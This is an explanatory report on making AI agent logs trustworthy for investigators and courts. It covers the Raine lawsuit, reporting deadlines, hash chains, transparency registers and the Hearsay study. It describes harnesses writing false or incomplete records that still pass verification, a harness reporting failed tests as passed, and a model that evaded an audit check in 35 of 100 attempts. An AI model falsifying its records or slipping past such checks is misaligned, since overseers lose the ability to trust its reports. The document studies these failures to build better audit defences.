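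Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint relies heavily on the logs. It alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

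In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the full history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times. These are the two sides' claims, not court findings.

The full conversations can settle part of this dispute, because a reader can count the referrals and see what came before and after each one. The flags are harder to interpret because it matters when the scores were calculated. Scores that OpenAI's systems calculated as the messages arrived would be evidence of what the company could have acted on, whereas scores from a classifier run later on saved messages would show only that the classifier could detect the danger. An investigator could distinguish the two if the log recorded a time and classifier version with each score.

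A score also doesn't show whether anyone saw it, so investigators need a record of human reviews too, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. They would have to ask doctors and witnesses whether Adam Raine would have lived without the chatbot, because logs can't show that.

### What a company can report in time

Some laws give companies only days to report an incident:

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers it | Deadline |
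| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A "critical safety incident", such as harm from a catastrophic risk or injury after a loss of control | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

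SB 53 would not cover request A. It applies to the companies that train the largest models, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until the postponed requirements for high-risk systems start. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that harm, not a security breach, triggers the duty to report. A flaw like EchoLeak doesn't have to be reported under Article 73 unless it leads to one of the listed harms.

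If the pharmacy's assistant counted as a medical device, the reporting deadline would mostly come from medical device law, because Article 73 leaves injuries from such devices to that law. Those rules already apply, and they allow ten days to report an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health.

If the trace survives, ten days is enough to write a useful report. An investigator can search by trace identifier and find the model version, the leaflet edition and the reply within minutes, and running replays takes perhaps a day. The Who&When experts needed about 27 minutes per log on average, so reading 40 other conversations with wrong answers based on edition 3 would take around 18 hours. Proving medically that ibuprofen caused the poisoning may take longer than ten days, but Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete report first and finish it later.

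Without the trace, more time to report doesn't help much. The deadline runs from the day the provider learns of the harm, which in this case is month eight. By then the pharmacy had already lawfully deleted the log, in month two or month seven. The report could still include the facts that edition 3 was in the database and that a customer remembers a wrong answer.

The pharmacy will also want to remove edition 3 immediately if it is still there, since other customers are at risk. Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Copying the database and the harness before the repair preserves the evidence and delays the repair by minutes.

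## How can an outsider tell that a log is complete and true?

Suppose the trace of request A has survived this time, and the customer sues the pharmacy. The pharmacy produces a log in which the assistant's reply ends with "Check with your pharmacist first", but the customer doesn't remember that sentence. The pharmacy's investigator could accept the log as genuine, but a court can't, because the pharmacy wrote the log and benefits from that sentence.

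The court needs to know whether the log is unchanged (nobody has altered it since the harness wrote it), complete (the harness left nothing out) and true (the entries matched events at the time). A log can be unchanged and still false, for example if the harness logged the extra sentence but never showed it to the customer. A true log can also contain a wrong answer, as a true record of request A would, because the answer it gave about ibuprofen was wrong.

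### What a hash chain exposes

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. The log could therefore be wrong even if everyone at the pharmacy is honest.

The usual remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. Here is one for request A, with invented and shortened hashes:

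| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The customer's question | None |
| 2 | The search returned edition 3 | 7c1e |
| 3 | The reply, in full | a94b |

The harness writes entry 1, computes its hash, 7c1e, and puts that in entry 2. It then hashes all of entry 2, including 7c1e, and puts the result, a94b, in entry 3. The hash of entry 3 is d310, which no entry contains yet. An outsider checks the chain by recomputing each hash and comparing it with the one stored in the next entry. If an employee has since changed "edition 3" to "edition 4" in entry 2, the outsider can detect the change because that entry's hash no longer matches the a94b in entry 3.

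Some changes show up only if someone outside the pharmacy received d310 at the time:

| What happened | Outsider has only the log | Outsider also has d310 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone changed or deleted entry 2 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone swapped entries 1 and 2 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone changed or deleted entry 3 | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Someone replaced the whole chain | Not exposed | Exposed |
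| The harness wrote a false entry 3 | Not exposed | Not exposed |

The disputed sentence is in entry 3, so without d310 the chain can't help the court.

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test of such a chain, with changes at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed every reordering and 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those that affected the final event. It missed every fork, in which two versions of a log share a beginning and then differ, because each version is consistent by itself. When the recorder also published one hash for every 100 events on a public blockchain, it detected every change, including the forks. The projected cost was $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about $7 a month for a pharmacy that handles 1,000 requests a day and logs ten events for each. A published hash protects only entries written before it was published. The paper says that entries written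 after an intruder has taken over the computer can't be trusted, and it does not aim to ensure that a log is complete.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A signature adds proof of who wrote the entry. But a harness that signs a false entry still reaches the top level, so the scale measures only one of the court's three concerns.

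### Registers and receipts

The pharmacy could also deposit its hashes with a transparency service. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define how such services work. Their architecture, known as SCITT, became a proposed internet standard in June 2026. They wrote it for statements about software, such as lists of components, and Kamimura's format applies it to refusals. Registration has four steps:

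1. The pharmacy signs a statement, which can contain a hash instead of sensitive text.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its own admission rules, which it must also register.
3. It adds the statement to a register in which nobody may change, delete or reorder anything, and which must look the same to everyone.
4. It returns a signed receipt, which anyone can check later without contacting the service.

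A receipt can be short even if the register is long. In one common design, the service hashes each statement, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash covers the whole register. The service signs that final hash. For a register of eight statements, the receipt contains three hashes. The outsider combines the statement's hash with the first to get the hash of a pair, combines that with the second to get the hash of four statements, and combines that with the third to get the hash of all eight. The result must match the hash the service signed. A register of about a million statements needs only 20 hashes per receipt.

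If the pharmacy had registered a hash of the reply on the day of request A, the court could check whether the text with the extra sentence matches it. A match would rule out a later addition, but it wouldn't prove that the customer saw the sentence. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", and they acknowledge that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. They advise rejecting any statement without a receipt from a trusted service. This prevents the pharmacy from producing an unregistered record when doing so helps its case, but it doesn't reveal records the pharmacy never registered.

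The pharmacy might also collude with the service, and Kamimura states that his format does not protect against this. They could replace an old entry and issue new receipts that match the replacement, but anyone who had kept an earlier receipt could show that the two histories conflict. Auditors can make such a replacement harder by regularly comparing the signed totals they have received, and the pharmacy can register with several services or publish the totals elsewhere. None of these measures helps if the pharmacy and the service agreed on a false entry from the start, because no earlier receipt would contradict it.

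The completeness invariant also misses a request if someone deletes the records of both its attempt and its outcome. If the harness makes one model call per request, an outsider would find the gap by comparing the log with the provider's usage figures, which nobody at the pharmacy can edit.

### A valid seal on a false record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider can check the record that a harness writes. They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework wrote the log itself. The other thirteen kept no such log. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen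 of the sixteen verdicts and also found no checkable record. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen projects were almost dormant.

They then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write 28 false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14. All 28 passed the chain's verification, as designed, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

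Records can also be incomplete without any bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 records were missing tool calls because of rejections for this and similar reasons. Every sentence in those records could be true, and a reader could not tell from them that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues found 33 records that would mislead a reader among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

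### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

In the main experiment, each of the five harnesses ran fourteen programming tasks twice, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Three models then read the 140 records, along with the failing test's output and the final code changes, and had to name the fault each run was meant to fix. They also read both the original and a copy with one careful change for 115 records, without seeing the two side by side. Volunteers did similar tasks on smaller samples.

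| Reader | Named the fault | Called altered copies altered | Called originals altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

With only the final code, the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs, so the records clearly helped. But a reader can understand a record well and still not notice that it is false. Gemini's 85% detection rate overstates its ability, because it also called two in five genuine records altered. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best balance between catching altered records and accepting genuine ones, but it still missed half of the changes and was no better at finding bigger ones.

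Omissions were even harder to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether the records from the hash-chain test were faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged more of the honest records than of the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did much better on records with an added sentence reporting a test run that had left no output in the record. It called all 14 of them unfaithful. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 11 of the 14 unfaithful, but it also called 11 of the 14 honest records unfaithful. When asked only what had happened in the run, even Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the added sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

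The models also overestimated the strength of their evidence. Each had to cite passages and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words, and they overstated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. It would therefore be risky to ask a model to summarise the pharmacy's log for the court and rate how well the log supports the summary.

These figures apply to careful changes. Dai and colleagues revised their method of altering records until a strong model could no longer reliably tell which copy in a pair had been altered. So readers would probably notice clumsier changes more often.

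### A second record outside the harness

*Hearsay* addresses this with a second record that the harness cannot edit. The harness can't run an agent without calling the model, so a separate program logs every request to the model and every reply. It also logs which programs start and which files change. A mechanical check then compares the two records. Text that appears only in the second record points to an omission, and text that appears only in the harness's record points to an addition or a change.

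The check needs exemptions for text that a harness properly writes without sending it to the model, such as a closing status message. This makes it important to know when the researchers wrote the rules:

| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses, some exemptions written afterwards | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named in advance |
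| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The middle row is the best evidence because nobody could have adjusted the rules to fit its records. The check also correctly reported missing text in 15 of those 84 unaltered records, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. The rules produced no false alarms but were still strict enough to detect mismatches. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the second record of a different task, the check flagged every one.

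A model given the rules and the second record then tried to add a false passage that the check would miss. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, all through the same gap. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a one-line fix, which caught all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

Logging only the traffic with the model is not enough. In another test, the harness reported a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in its own record, so the two accounts of the conversation matched. The program that logged activity on the computer had recorded the real result. It revealed the false report in all 11 runs where this happened and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs. For the pharmacy, the equivalent would be a separate record of the database search, because a log of model traffic would show the three passages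 that entered the prompt but not the current leaflet that the harness dropped.

### What the results leave open

All the tasks involved programming, took at most seven minutes, and ran in one research team's sandbox. A check for text that appears in only one record could behave differently with long conversations, or with a harness that reformats replies before showing them to customers. Even with no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5%, which would mean 35 false alarms a day for the pharmacy.

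The method also assumes that the operator, who runs the computers, is honest. It guards against a faulty or dishonest harness, but the pharmacy operates both the harness and the computer that would hold the second record. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the main GPT-5.5 test. Every copy matched the second record exactly, and the check reached the same findings from either source. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

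Logging adds little delay. The program that logged model traffic added about one millisecond per call. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. Most of what Aegis does in that time is sending the call to a separate server and applying the deployer's rules, rather than logging.

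The second record needed 1.08 times the space of the harnesses' records but took up 2.78 times as much in practice, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the program kept each version.

The biggest drawback for the pharmacy would be the privacy risk. A second record of request A is another copy of a question about lithium. A thief could steal that copy, a court could demand it, and the pharmacy has to delete it when the retention period ends. Storing only hashes would hide much of the text, but an auditor could then tell only that two messages differ, not how.

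### When the log is missing

Sometimes there is no log to check, or the log lacks a field the auditor needs. Nian and colleagues show that a single missing field can make it impossible to decide whether an agent followed a rule, however many events the log holds. For example, if the pharmacy's ordering tool doesn't record whether a customer had a prescription, an auditor can't tell a lawful order from an unlawful one.

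Nian and colleagues also describe a way to estimate from the output itself which agent wrote each part of a text. While each agent writes, the system slightly shifts the agent's choice of words according to a secret key, which an auditor can later use to make the estimate. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it named the right agent in only 21.5–24.5% of cases, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. This result may be weak, because a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time. However, the other methods scored well below that, which suggests that the test used a stricter measure than a single guess.

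Someone has to build the signal in before anything goes wrong, and it can show only who wrote a passage. For request A, it might show that the assistant wrote the disputed sentence, but not which leaflet the assistant had received. Nian and colleagues say that such recovery can't repair a tampered record.

### Is an agent's log like a flight recorder?

Several projects compare their logs to an aircraft's flight recorder, a comparison that most agent logs fail, according to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026). Investigators trust a flight recorder because its manufacturer, not the airline, builds and seals it, and because an independent investigator controls when and how it is opened. A signed agent log is more like a logbook that the crew writes, even if they write it honestly and carefully.

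*Agent Flight Recorder* only partly meets this test. Because its hashes are published, the operator can't remove the evidence of later changes, but the operator still runs the recorder, and an action that bypasses it leaves no trace. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes itself as a black-box recorder for agents, aims to capture what crossed the network instead of relying on a framework's own logs. That is closer to the second record in *Hearsay*, though the operator could still control the computer that captures the traffic.

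Sokolov proposes adding a security chip that measures the software a computer loads and signs the result, together with a hash of the agent's logged action and a fresh random number from the auditor. In a small test, the auditor's software accepted an unmodified system, detected a substituted model and an old signature presented as new, and rejected a forged action. The test used a software imitation of the chip and a stand-in for the model, so it shows that the steps work together, but not that real hardware would be secure. Sokolov also points out that the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. For request A, the chip could help show that the pharmacy was running the approved harness. But if that harness drops messages, as SWE-agent did, the records would be incomplete even though the chip's signature was valid.

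### Who could keep the second record?

Several organisations already see part of the pharmacy's traffic:

| Second writer | What it would see | What it would miss | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Each full prompt, including the leaflet passages, and each reply, including the one its filter withheld in request B | The database search and the customer's screen | May share the blame; usually deletes its copy within 30 days |
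| Cloud host | Programs, files and network connections | Usually the text inside encrypted connections | Works for the pharmacy |
| Tool operator | Calls to its own tool, such as the stock check for ibuprofen | The lithium, the leaflet and the reply | Sees too little to check the answer |
| Outside auditor | All model traffic, and the database search if the pharmacy allows it | Anything that bypasses the auditor's equipment | Has to handle health data; the pharmacy probably pays it |

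The provider looks like the best candidate for request A. Its copy would show the reply as it left the model, but the harness could have added or removed a sentence before the text reached the screen. Only a screenshot or a program on the customer's device would provide a record of the displayed text that is independent of the pharmacy.

The pharmacy would prefer to blame the model, while the provider would prefer to blame the outdated leaflet. Because their interests differ, agreement between their records on what was in the prompt is stronger evidence than either record alone. That evidence is weaker if both would benefit from leaving out the same thing, for example if both had ignored earlier warnings about the assistant.

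The harder problem is that the provider's copy may no longer exist when a court needs it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies within a day, but the customer in request A fell ill after eight months. By then the provider would normally have deleted its copy, and with zero data retention it might never have stored one. The provider could instead sign a hash of each prompt and reply when it sends the reply, and the pharmacy could register that signature with a transparency service. The court could then check the pharmacy's version without the provider keeping any text, as long as the pharmacy had kept its own.
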